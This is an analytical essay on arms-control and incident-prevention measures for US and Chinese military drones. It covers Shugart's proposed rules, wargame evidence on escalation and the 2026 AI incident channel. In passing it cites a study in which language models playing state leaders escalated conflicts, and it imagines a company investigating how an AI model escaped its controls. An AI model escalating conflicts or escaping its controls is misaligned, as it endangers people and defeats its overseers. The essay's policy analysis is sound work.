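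In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at an American national laboratory, argue that governments must have "AI-compatible communication protocols" in place before they deploy autonomous weapons. Governments usually clear up a misunderstanding by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. But an AI system can fail in ways that its own engineers cannot explain, leaving its government unable to account for the accident or promise that it won't happen again.

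The deadline has passed for Russia and Ukraine, which have already used such weapons, but mostly not for rival navies at peace. Still, explaining why a weapon fired may matter less than the argument implies. A government that doesn't know why its drone fired can still say where its other drones are and that it has ordered them home, and the other side can check on radar where they are and whether they are returning.

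### Shugart's three stages

The most detailed proposal is by Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, who wrote it for CNAS in 2024. Few people had worked on the subject. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS for work on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons, and a workshop there at which one participant said that people had probably spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

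Shugart discusses American and Chinese craft at sea and in the air, whether or not an operator steers them. He doesn't think a ban on autonomous weapons would work. In a war, each side would try to cut the other's communications, so both would need craft that could fight without communications, and any limits on autonomy would probably not survive the first large battle. He thinks rules for peacetime encounters are more realistic, and proposes introducing them in three stages, each building on the last.

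The United States would first declare, on its own, that it applies the 2014 memorandum, the 2015 annex on aircraft and CUES to its uncrewed vessels and aircraft. It would reserve the right to suspend the rules at any time. Allies and partners would then make matching declarations about CUES. Shugart names nine of them, including Japan, Australia, Indonesia and France.

Next, American officials would use the existing maritime talks with China to negotiate small amendments stating that the current texts cover uncrewed craft. Both governments would also promise to follow the international traffic rules as far as practicable until the civil bodies had revised them. Either side could suspend these measures too.

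A fuller agreement would come last. It would include:

- radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could communicate with uncrewed ones, where that is feasible;
- a signal that a craft has "gone rogue", meaning that nobody effectively controls it any longer;
- a promise not to blind the sensors that uncrewed craft use for navigation and avoiding collisions, or to interfere with their control links;
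- areas where uncrewed craft may operate only without weapons;
- a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines.

Either side could exempt its uncrewed systems from all of this for as long as it needed to, except from the nuclear ban.

The rule on blinding closes a gap that Shugart found in the 2014 memorandum. Under the memorandum, captains should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its crew, but there is no provision on cameras. A laser pointed at a drone boat injures nobody, but it may prevent the boat's cameras from detecting the ship using the laser.

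China would give up more than the United States under this rule. American drones watch China's coast far more than Chinese drones watch California's, and jamming is a cheap way to hinder them without bringing them down. China might more readily accept a narrower rule that protected collision-avoidance sensors but not surveillance cameras, though this would be harder to apply to a drone that uses one camera for both purposes.

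The areas for unarmed craft are a less strict version of an idea in the 2021 report. Horowitz and Scharre had considered keeping autonomous systems out of some places, such as demilitarised zones or the routes of airliners. They recognised that the most dangerous places are those that two states both claim, where staying out looks like giving up the claim. Under Shugart's proposal, craft could still enter, but without weapons. He also doubts that the two governments would ever agree on a permanent map, so they would define only the types of area in advance, and their armed forces would announce the locations when tension rose. The United States has more to lose from this proposal than China, because an unarmed zone near Taiwan would remove American armed drones but leave China's missiles on the mainland in place.

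Attempts to make the craft themselves more reliable also raise the problem of unequal gains. Horowitz and Scharre discuss sharing testing methods, which would make a rival less likely to field a drone with dangerous faults but would also help it build a better weapon. Rules of behaviour mostly avoid this problem, since turning to starboard on time doesn't make a drone more dangerous in a war.

The right to suspend the rules makes the agreement easier to sign, and a government that no longer wants to follow them can say so instead of cheating. But a suspension could cause alarm. If Beijing suspended the rules during a dispute over Taiwan, American commanders would have to ask whether it was about to attack. A government planning a surprise attack would keep the rules formally in force until the last minute, while one that was only nervous might suspend them early and look more threatening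 than it was. A notice period of a few days would make a suspension less frightening, but each side would stay bound by the rules for those days.

### What a rival can check

Shugart would limit the rules, as far as possible, to things the other side can see for itself. When two governments distrust each other, a promise that neither can check creates suspicion even if both keep it.

A ship's crew can see a drone's lights and markings, whether it gives way when it should and, on some craft, whether it carries weapons. They can also measure its position, speed and height, and compare these with what it broadcasts. They cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering it, or what it will do if somebody attacks it or comes very close. They often cannot be sure who owns it, since makers sell the same model to several countries, or whether a navy or a contractor operates it. They also cannot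 count all the small craft in an area, because some are hard to detect.

Arms inspectors have sometimes checked things that are invisible from outside. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they told the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same, by measuring the neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz give this example and add that nobody has an equivalent instrument for software.

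Applied to Shugart's own provisions, the test gives mixed results.

| Provision | What the other side can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Working frequencies | Whether anyone answers | Whether the answer comes from a person or a program |
| Signal for loss of control | Whether the craft sends it | Whether it is true |
| No blinding or jamming | That something is interfering, and often from which direction | Whether anyone intended it |
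| Unarmed areas | Weapons carried in plain view | Weapons inside the hull, and craft it hasn't detected |
| No nuclear weapons aboard | Very little | Almost everything that matters |

The nuclear ban fares worst, and it is the one provision that neither side could suspend. Shugart himself lists the presence of nuclear weapons among the things rivals cannot readily verify. An expert he interviewed warned that the ban might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a particular ship or aircraft carries them. The ban may still be worth having, because a state gives up little by promising not to do something it has no wish to do. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country with a nuclear-armed uncrewed submarine, fighter or bomber.

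A rival can learn part of a drone's programming by provoking it, for example by flying a fighter straight at it three times and seeing whether it breaks away at the same distance each time. Shugart calls this "stimulative intelligence". It gives armed forces a reason to make the kind of approach that the rules are supposed to prevent. If a navy published its drones' ordinary avoidance rules, a rival would have less to learn from such flights, though it would still want to know how the drones react when they seem to be in real danger.

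States may also keep the parts of an agreement that suit them and break the rest, and Shugart worries about the effect of this in a crisis. A Chinese ship dazzling an American drone would be a nuisance without an agreement, but under one China would be breaking a promise to the United States, and some in Washington would say that the breach justified a stronger response. An agreement could therefore make an incident worse. How serious this is depends on how clear the evidence of a breach is, which is a good reason to prefer rules about distances and turns to rules about intentions.

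### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS and the Hoover Institution at Stanford University tried out Shugart's options in a tabletop exercise, a wargame in which people talk through their decisions. Shugart developed it with Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's wargaming programme. The workshop that Founders Pledge describes included a scenario exercise, apparently the same one. The workshop brought together people from AI companies, governments and armed forces, and scholars of AI risk.

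Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* sets out the scenario, which takes place around 2030. China is pushing into waters and airspace that the Philippines also claims, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support its ally. Both powers have large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines in the area. Operators steer some of these remotely, with a poor view of what is around them, and AI runs others. Both sides know that striking first in a naval battle gives a large advantage.

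The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them, or accepted and then broke them. Shugart gave Breaking Defense several reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would put some pressure on China and let Washington set the terms of later talks. American craft would also at least not add to the confusion, as a careful driver has fewer accidents even on a road full of reckless ones.

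Some invented figures illustrate the comparison with driving. Suppose that each side's craft independently make a dangerous mistake in 10 per cent of close meetings, and that one mistake is enough to cause an incident. Then 19 per cent of meetings end in an incident. If only the American craft adopt clear rules and their mistakes fall to 1 per cent, the incident rate drops to about 11 per cent. If the Chinese craft do the same, it drops to 2 per cent. In this example, one side acting alone achieves about half of the possible reduction.

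A published promise to give way works when both sides want to avoid a collision. In waters that both claim, a rival can use it to work out how to push the other side back. The United States would have some protection because it could suspend its declaration, but doing so each time China pushed would soon make the declaration worthless. Shugart also acknowledges that China might become more suspicious of the rules if the United States announced them first.

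The exercise provided less evidence that the rules would work in a severe crisis, when, Shugart reports, one or both governments may set them aside. Some leaders might even find the rules a hindrance, since they could want to use uncrewed craft for risky moves they would not order a crew to make.

These findings come from one exercise with one scenario, and Shugart drafted the options, convened the players and wrote up the results. The players may also have come to think well of the rules after spending a day working on them. Their support for acting alone is best taken as the considered opinion of specialists. The finding about a crisis is a little more convincing because it went against what the organisers hoped to build.

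### The half-rung

Strategists often describe a conflict as a ladder on which each rung is a more serious step than the last. Sending a protest is near the bottom, and killing the other side's sailors is much higher. Shugart calls the destruction of an uncrewed craft a "half-rung" between such steps. A leader who feels he must do something can sink a drone boat. The other side then has no deaths to avenge and can respond by sinking a drone boat in return.

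Real cases give this some support. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Moscow publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million. President Trump said that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

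*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes these incidents, then tests the idea more carefully in a wargame, where the designer can change only whether there is a crew. Comparing real incidents can't isolate the effect of having a crew because the incidents also differ in other ways.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams of three to five. Each team played American officers planning a response to a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan, an American ally, and Katunia, a hostile state. Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan with a missile, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a small crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Every team had 30 minutes to agree on a plan.

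| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the wreck | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Spoke of punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

All three teams given the crewed scenario chose military strikes, and none of the other four did. Seven teams is a very small sample, but chance does not explain this split very well. If the crew had made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, a random draw would have given the crewed scenario to exactly those three only once in 35 times.

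The discussions suggest why the teams differed. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one proposed sending Katunia a bill. The same team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Among the teams that had lost a crew, an army colonel announced that "the gloves are off", and some players considered recovering the bodies a duty that needed no argument.

Still, no team ignored the attack on the drone, because the players feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft. One team moved its flights away from the border and asked for a public condemnation. Another wanted fighters to escort future drones and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. A third sent a protest, raised the alert level of American forces and flew another reconnaissance mission. The fourth staged a show of force. These responses were milder than an airstrike, but fighter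 escorts would send pilots back to the area where drones were supposed to replace them.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. They chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

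Lin-Greenberg's evidence is good for the case he tested, the loss of a single unarmed drone. Shugart's crisis involves hundreds of craft, some of which a fleet relies on for surveillance. If China destroyed ten American surveillance drones in an hour, the carrier's commander would have to consider that the losses were preparation for a missile attack. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a harsher response, particularly if they made it hard for a force to do its job. Shooting down the first drone is therefore likely to count as only a half-rung of escalation, but this becomes less reliable with each further loss.

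An agreement that protects drones from harassment would take away an option that leaders may want in a crisis, because harassing a drone kills nobody. Shugart would let either side suspend the rules, and sees their benefit in ordinary times, when they might prevent the accident that starts a crisis. That is reasonable, but it means the rules would help least during a crisis, when fear of a first strike is greatest.

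### Forces that react at machine speed

In Lin-Greenberg's games, people had half an hour to decide. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which some forces could make decisions without human input. Deterrence has always meant people persuading other people not to do something. With autonomous forces, according to an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, people will also have to deter machines, and machines will deter both people and each other.

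The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in RAND's game. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal their resolve. The study suggests that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

RAND calls its study exploratory and recommends further games with other scenarios. Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the study, complains in a RAND commentary, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on discussions of AI in war.

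In both sets of games, the presence of a crew mattered. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams in the crewed scenario recommended airstrikes, so an attacker who might kill Americans has to expect them. This makes a crewed aircraft a better deterrent than a drone. Because a drone has no crew to kill, its loss is easier to forgive.

The results of Lin-Greenberg's and RAND's wargames seem to conflict on whether uncrewed forces make escalation more or less likely. Most of the difference comes from who chose the response. Lin-Greenberg's drone was remotely piloted, and the officers who argued over its loss had time to talk each other out of an airstrike. In RAND's game, the machines could react before such a discussion began. So losing a drone can be an intermediate step on the escalation ladder only if a person decides how to respond. The declaration that autonomous craft will return fire leaves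 that decision to the craft. Rules to limit escalation should instead have a craft under fire move away while its commanders think.

RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a destroyer turns its guns away and slows down, an officer on the other side will probably understand, but software will react only if its programming covers those moves. An agreement could list a few such moves, so that both navies program their craft to recognise them and respond by moving farther away.

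The players used autonomous settings as a signal, but this would be difficult to repeat at sea because, as Shugart's test implies, a rival cannot see which mode a drone is in. A government would have to announce the change, and the rival would have to decide whether to believe the announcement. A rival that believed it would also know that the drones might now react faster than anyone could call them off.

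Experiments with language models have raised similar worries. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which five models, including GPT-4, played the leaders of states, and all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Those models are now well out of date. A patrol boat's collision-avoidance program also works differently from a language model, so the result matters more for the advice commanders receive than for how two boats pass each other.

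### Whether safer encounters invite more risk

If losing a drone rarely brings retaliation, a rival has less reason to avoid shooting one down. Lin-Greenberg tested this in another wargame and found that leaders may be more willing to attack a drone than a crewed aircraft. He still thinks drones help to control escalation, because the response to each loss is mild.

Whether Lin-Greenberg is right depends on how often governments retaliate for each kind of attack and how many more attacks drones attract. Suppose a government responds with airstrikes to 80 per cent of attacks on its crewed aircraft and 5 per cent of attacks on its drones. Replacing the aircraft with drones would then reduce the number of airstrikes as long as the rival attacked fewer than sixteen times as often. If the real figures were similar, his conclusion would be fairly safe. If the government responded with airstrikes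 to 20 per cent of attacks on its drones, because they were armed or the losses had mounted, four times as many attacks would cancel the benefit.

Rules could encourage risk in the same way. Pilots who trust a drone to turn away at 500 metres may fly closer to it than they would to one they didn't understand. In the earlier example, American rules alone cut incidents from 19 per cent of meetings to about 11 per cent. If Chinese crews responded by flying closer and their rate of dangerous mistakes doubled to 20 per cent, incidents would rise to about 21 per cent, slightly more than with no rules.

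Governments might also send more patrols if a rule made them safer. The United States, for example, could fly more surveillance flights near the Chinese coast. A rule that halved the risk of each encounter but doubled the number of encounters would leave the number of accidents unchanged.

None of these experiments measured how navies change their behaviour after a few years under such rules, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is probably smaller where the careless side would still lose an expensive aircraft or its own pilot through a mistake, as nearly happened when the Russian fighter hit the Reaper over the Black Sea. It may be larger between two cheap drones. An agreement could at least make the effect visible by having both sides report each year's incidents and close encounters, including the distance of each encounter.

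## What governments agreed in 2026

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel's name resembles that of the autonomous incidents agreement Horowitz and Scharre had proposed, but the published wording covers AI in general and does not mention drones. The two countries also promised a memorandum between their armed forces, which is closer to what ships and aircraft need. In November the two presidents reportedly agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The same month, a UN conference extended its separate talks on autonomous weapons.

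### The September texts

At a summit in Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI. These were to be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The proposal left out US controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

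Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The news item *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two lists' passages on AI together, and they are almost identical.

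| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term. The difference could matter because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people. An official who read the American text that way might think the channel did not cover a patrol boat's navigation software.

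The two governments have used the same term to mean different things before. After the May summit both spoke of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that the White House presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. An "AI incident" is a narrower idea, but the two governments have not published a definition of that either.

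At the end of the Chinese list, outside the eight numbered results, the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes this promise to the Chinese statement, which it calls "light on details". It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw in the summit an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

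On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the American administration were holding up the memorandum. Negotiators were trying to agree on it before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week. By 5 December neither government had announced that the memorandum had been signed or that the AI dialogue due in November had taken place. The next obvious occasion for the signing and the dialogue is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the two presidents plan to meet again.

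None of the published provisions establishes a status signal or a rule of behaviour for uncrewed craft. The memorandum could still include such measures, since "prevention" is a broad word and nobody has published a draft, or its negotiators could leave them to a new annex to the 2014 memorandum.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The public knows about their understanding on military AI mainly from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, covers the interview. Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation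 should start without human involvement.

The two versions set different rules. The first would rule out autonomous craft altogether, which neither country seems to intend. A patrol boat that reconsiders its course once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, and no officer could take part in all of them. The second would allow the boat to steer itself but does not define "major". For example, answering a warning shot with machine-gun fire is a small action that could start a large fight.

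The third version is the least strict. An officer who orders fifty drones into the air has been involved in launching the operation, even if the drones' software then picks every target. The Russian drone strike that killed three people at Zaporizhzhia would probably have met this requirement, because an operator apparently sent the drone towards the petrol station. On any reading except the first, the understanding does little to address collisions, lost links or programs that react to each other, because all of these can happen in operations that a human has properly ordered.

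Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). But Bessent's word is not the only evidence for it. The Chinese account of the September meeting had already included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) links that sentence to a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

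The 2024 statement is easier to interpret because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which governments already reserve for very few people. Both countries can keep the promise without changing much. Outsiders cannot verify it, but each side has its own strong reasons not to let a program launch nuclear weapons. The term "military decisions" has no clear boundary, so a government may find that it has promised human involvement in the situations for which it bought autonomous craft, such as when communications are jammed.

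### What an incident channel needs

For the new channel to help after a drone accident, the two governments have to settle at least what counts as an incident, who sends and receives the message, what it contains, how quickly it must arrive, and what reason the recipient would have to answer.

In September the American proposal covered AI incidents that could affect national security, which would plausibly include a drone adrift near Taiwan. By November Bessent was describing a narrower category, alerts about serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He discussed these alerts together with ways to test advanced models before release. A drone boat may run on a chart, a radar and a few thousand lines of rules, without any such model, so an incident involving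 one might not be covered.

American officials could use a broader definition. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US agency for technical standards, includes cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". A drone that rammed a foreign ship because of a software fault would easily qualify. But NIST was describing how American organisations handle incidents at home, and China has not adopted its definition. China might also want to include incidents that Washington would leave out. Lonergan notes that Chinese leaders see AI partly as a matter of regime and party security, so they could consider an American chatbot that helped organise a protest a more serious incident than a lost drone.

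The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier subject in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. The agreement defined these incidents by what had happened, so neither side had to find out the cause before reporting one. A similar definition for drones could cover any craft that has left its operators' control and may enter the other side's waters or airspace. The operators could then report the craft without first deciding whether its software counted as AI.

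**Contacts.** Nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Fudan University analysis, citing Reuters, notes that the two trade teams were mainly coordinating the AI talks, though neither government had settled on a final arrangement. It gives the sensible reason that the trade negotiators meet often and have a stable connection. It also predicted that the talks would lean towards trade matters such as export controls, although Bessent kept chips out of his September proposal.

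Trade officials may be good people to discuss the safety of commercial AI models, but they would be poorly placed to handle an incident involving a drone. A treasury official would have to find somebody in the navy who knew where the craft was, and the Chinese official on the other end would have to do the same. The two militaries already have working-level safety talks and a group on crisis communication. The simplest solution would be for the AI channel to refer any incident involving a vessel or aircraft directly to the military channel, and for the governments to put this in writing so that officers know which line to use.

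A new trade war could also interrupt the contacts that a trade channel depends on, and in Shenzhen the two governments had still not settled the future of their tariff truce. Military contacts can be interrupted too, as when China broke them off in 2022. But separate trade and military channels would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

The first message after a drone accident could be very short, giving only the type and number of craft, when the operators lost control, the last known position, course and speed, what the craft will probably do next, and when the next message will come. The Chinese and American officers could agree on a code for each item, as the US and Soviet navies did with their signals, so that neither side has to wait for a translator. Given India's experience with the BrahMos, the message should leave the cause blank unless the sender is certain of it.

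Bessent has promised "prompt" notices. A drone boat that loses its link 30 nautical miles outside a rival's territorial waters and continues towards them at 20 knots will reach them in 90 minutes, so the rival would need notice before then. An aerial drone flying at 180 knots would cover the same distance in ten minutes. A company investigating how an AI model escaped its controls might need several days to learn what to report. A single time limit would be too long for the drones or too short for the company.

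Operators also need time to notice the problem. Drones often lose contact briefly, and requiring a message after every interruption would produce so many messages that officers might stop reading them. The two sides could instead base the deadline on distance, requiring a message whenever a craft without contact comes within, say, an hour's travel of the other side's territory or ships.

Admitting a fault is embarrassing, reveals a weakness and may tell the rival where to find a valuable drone that nobody is controlling. The admission is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of retaliation enough to outweigh these harms. Suppose a government expects a 20 per cent chance of retaliation if it stays silent and a 5 per cent chance if it admits the fault. If retaliation would do it 100 units of harm, the admission prevents 15 units on average, and the government should speak up as long as embarrassment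 and the risk of capture do it less harm than that. Now suppose its rival has heard several false excuses and mostly disbelieves them. If the admission lowers the chance of retaliation only to 15 per cent, it prevents just 5 units, and silence may well look better.

The channel becomes more valuable as states build a record of honest reports, but false reports ruin it for everyone. At INCSEA's annual review, officers could expose each other's false claims. The 2026 texts include no comparable review, though the AI dialogue could partly fill that role if its participants met regularly and reviewed past alerts.

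Governments have more reason to disclose incidents involving drones than those involving the AI models that Bessent mostly talks about. If a model misbehaves inside an American company's computers, China may never find out unless someone tells it, so the company and the US government can hope to keep it secret. But a drone that strays towards a Chinese destroyer is already on the ship's radar. Its owner gains little by hiding the incident, and can still influence how the captain interprets it by explaining what happened.

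### Confidence without verification

Lonergan judges the September steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they do not limit either country's AI and include no means of enforcement or verification. She looks to the Cold War for some idea of their prospects, but warns that both the politics and the technology are different now.

The Cold War record gives modest reason to hope that communication channels will help, and somewhat more reason when officials use them constantly. The 1963 hotline was a teletype link that operators tested every hour, with the Americans sending on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, so both governments knew that it worked and that someone was at the other end. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, whose staff exchanged routine notices, such as those about missile launches, around the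 clock. This regular use was an advantage because an alarming message would arrive by a familiar route and in a familiar form.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for regular talks between Washington and Beijing. They write for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that is also working on CATALINK, a resilient global communications system. They published the article on 25 September and wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The texts that appeared over the following day announced a channel but did not yet provide one.

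The record of US–Chinese military contacts supports their case. Admiral Aquilino's Chinese counterparts would not talk to him, and better equipment would hardly have helped. A habit of regular calls gives officials on both sides a reason to answer regardless of the day's politics, and it makes a sudden silence more noticeable. But the habit takes years to form, and senior leaders on either side can end it with a single order.

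Lonergan argues that both governments might nevertheless persist because they worry about miscalculation, particularly where AI touches decisions on nuclear weapons, even though each sees AI as central to their rivalry and expects military advantages from it. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China listed "escalation of conflicts" among the dangers. The lack of verification weakens the September promises, but it also helps to explain why Beijing, which distrusts inspections, could accept them.

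Some experts are interested in going further. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that mistrust is the main obstacle, but that specialists see room for designated communication protocols in crisis management. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), an American and a Chinese author consider what steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such joint work is useful because each author knows which words would be unacceptable at home. However, the Brookings work mainly covers what governments should let AI do, and two navies could agree completely on that and still have no signal for a drone that has lost its link.

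### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At their November 2026 conference, they gave a group of government experts two more years to work on an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The group's 2023 mandate, under which it had been due to report to that conference, also avoided that question. Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, counts 13 years of UN talks without binding rules.

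The members decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can block any text. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient and has preferred voluntary commitments. China has spoken in favour of a ban on a narrow class of weapons. In a 2018 paper, it described these weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An armed patrol drone that had lost its communications link might have the first three features, but with fixed software and an ordinary gun it would not have the last two.

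The drafts the group discussed in 2024 and 2025 were mostly about whether an attack would be lawful, for example whether a commander could distinguish soldiers from civilians and exercise enough judgement over the use of force. They contained no technical standards for one country's craft to recognise or avoid another's. The group had addressed accident prevention indirectly in 2019, when it adopted principles that called for risk assessments during design and safeguards against hacking and false data. Its 2023 report added that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

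Limits on area and duration would make some accidents less dangerous. A drone boat that cannot fire outside a defined area, or more than six hours after launch, may still drift into a rival's waters, but it is less likely to shoot anyone there. The limit would reassure the rival's captain only if he knew about it, and these principles don't require a state to tell him. A voluntary declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 comes slightly closer to preventing accidents, because it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But this too concerns the owner's control over its own systems, and gives the other side no information about how they will behave.

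The talks about prohibitions and the talks about accidents have run separately partly because they concern different situations. The UN convention is part of the law of armed conflict, whereas INCSEA and its successors are for forces that are not fighting. The convention also covers only weapons. The glider that China seized in 2016 was unarmed, as are many surveillance drones that could collide with a warship, so even the strictest treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover them.

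The negotiators also differ. Diplomats and lawyers from over a hundred countries meet in Geneva, with campaigners watching, and many of those countries will never operate drones near a Chinese destroyer. Officers from two navies can agree on a minimum distance without consulting the Geneva delegations. It is also easier to check whether a drone kept that distance than whether a human approved a target.

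Political concerns probably also keep the subjects apart. Supporters of a ban have reason to fear that rules for safe encounters would make autonomous weapons look normal, and that governments opposed to a ban would offer such rules as a substitute. Navies have reason to keep a practical matter out of a forum where one objection can block agreement. The separation has drawbacks, since a drone maker may eventually have to satisfy both sets of rules and the two groups could define autonomy differently. But it also means that the United States and China don't have to wait until 2028, when the experts' new mandate ends, to agree on what a drone boat should do when it loses contact.
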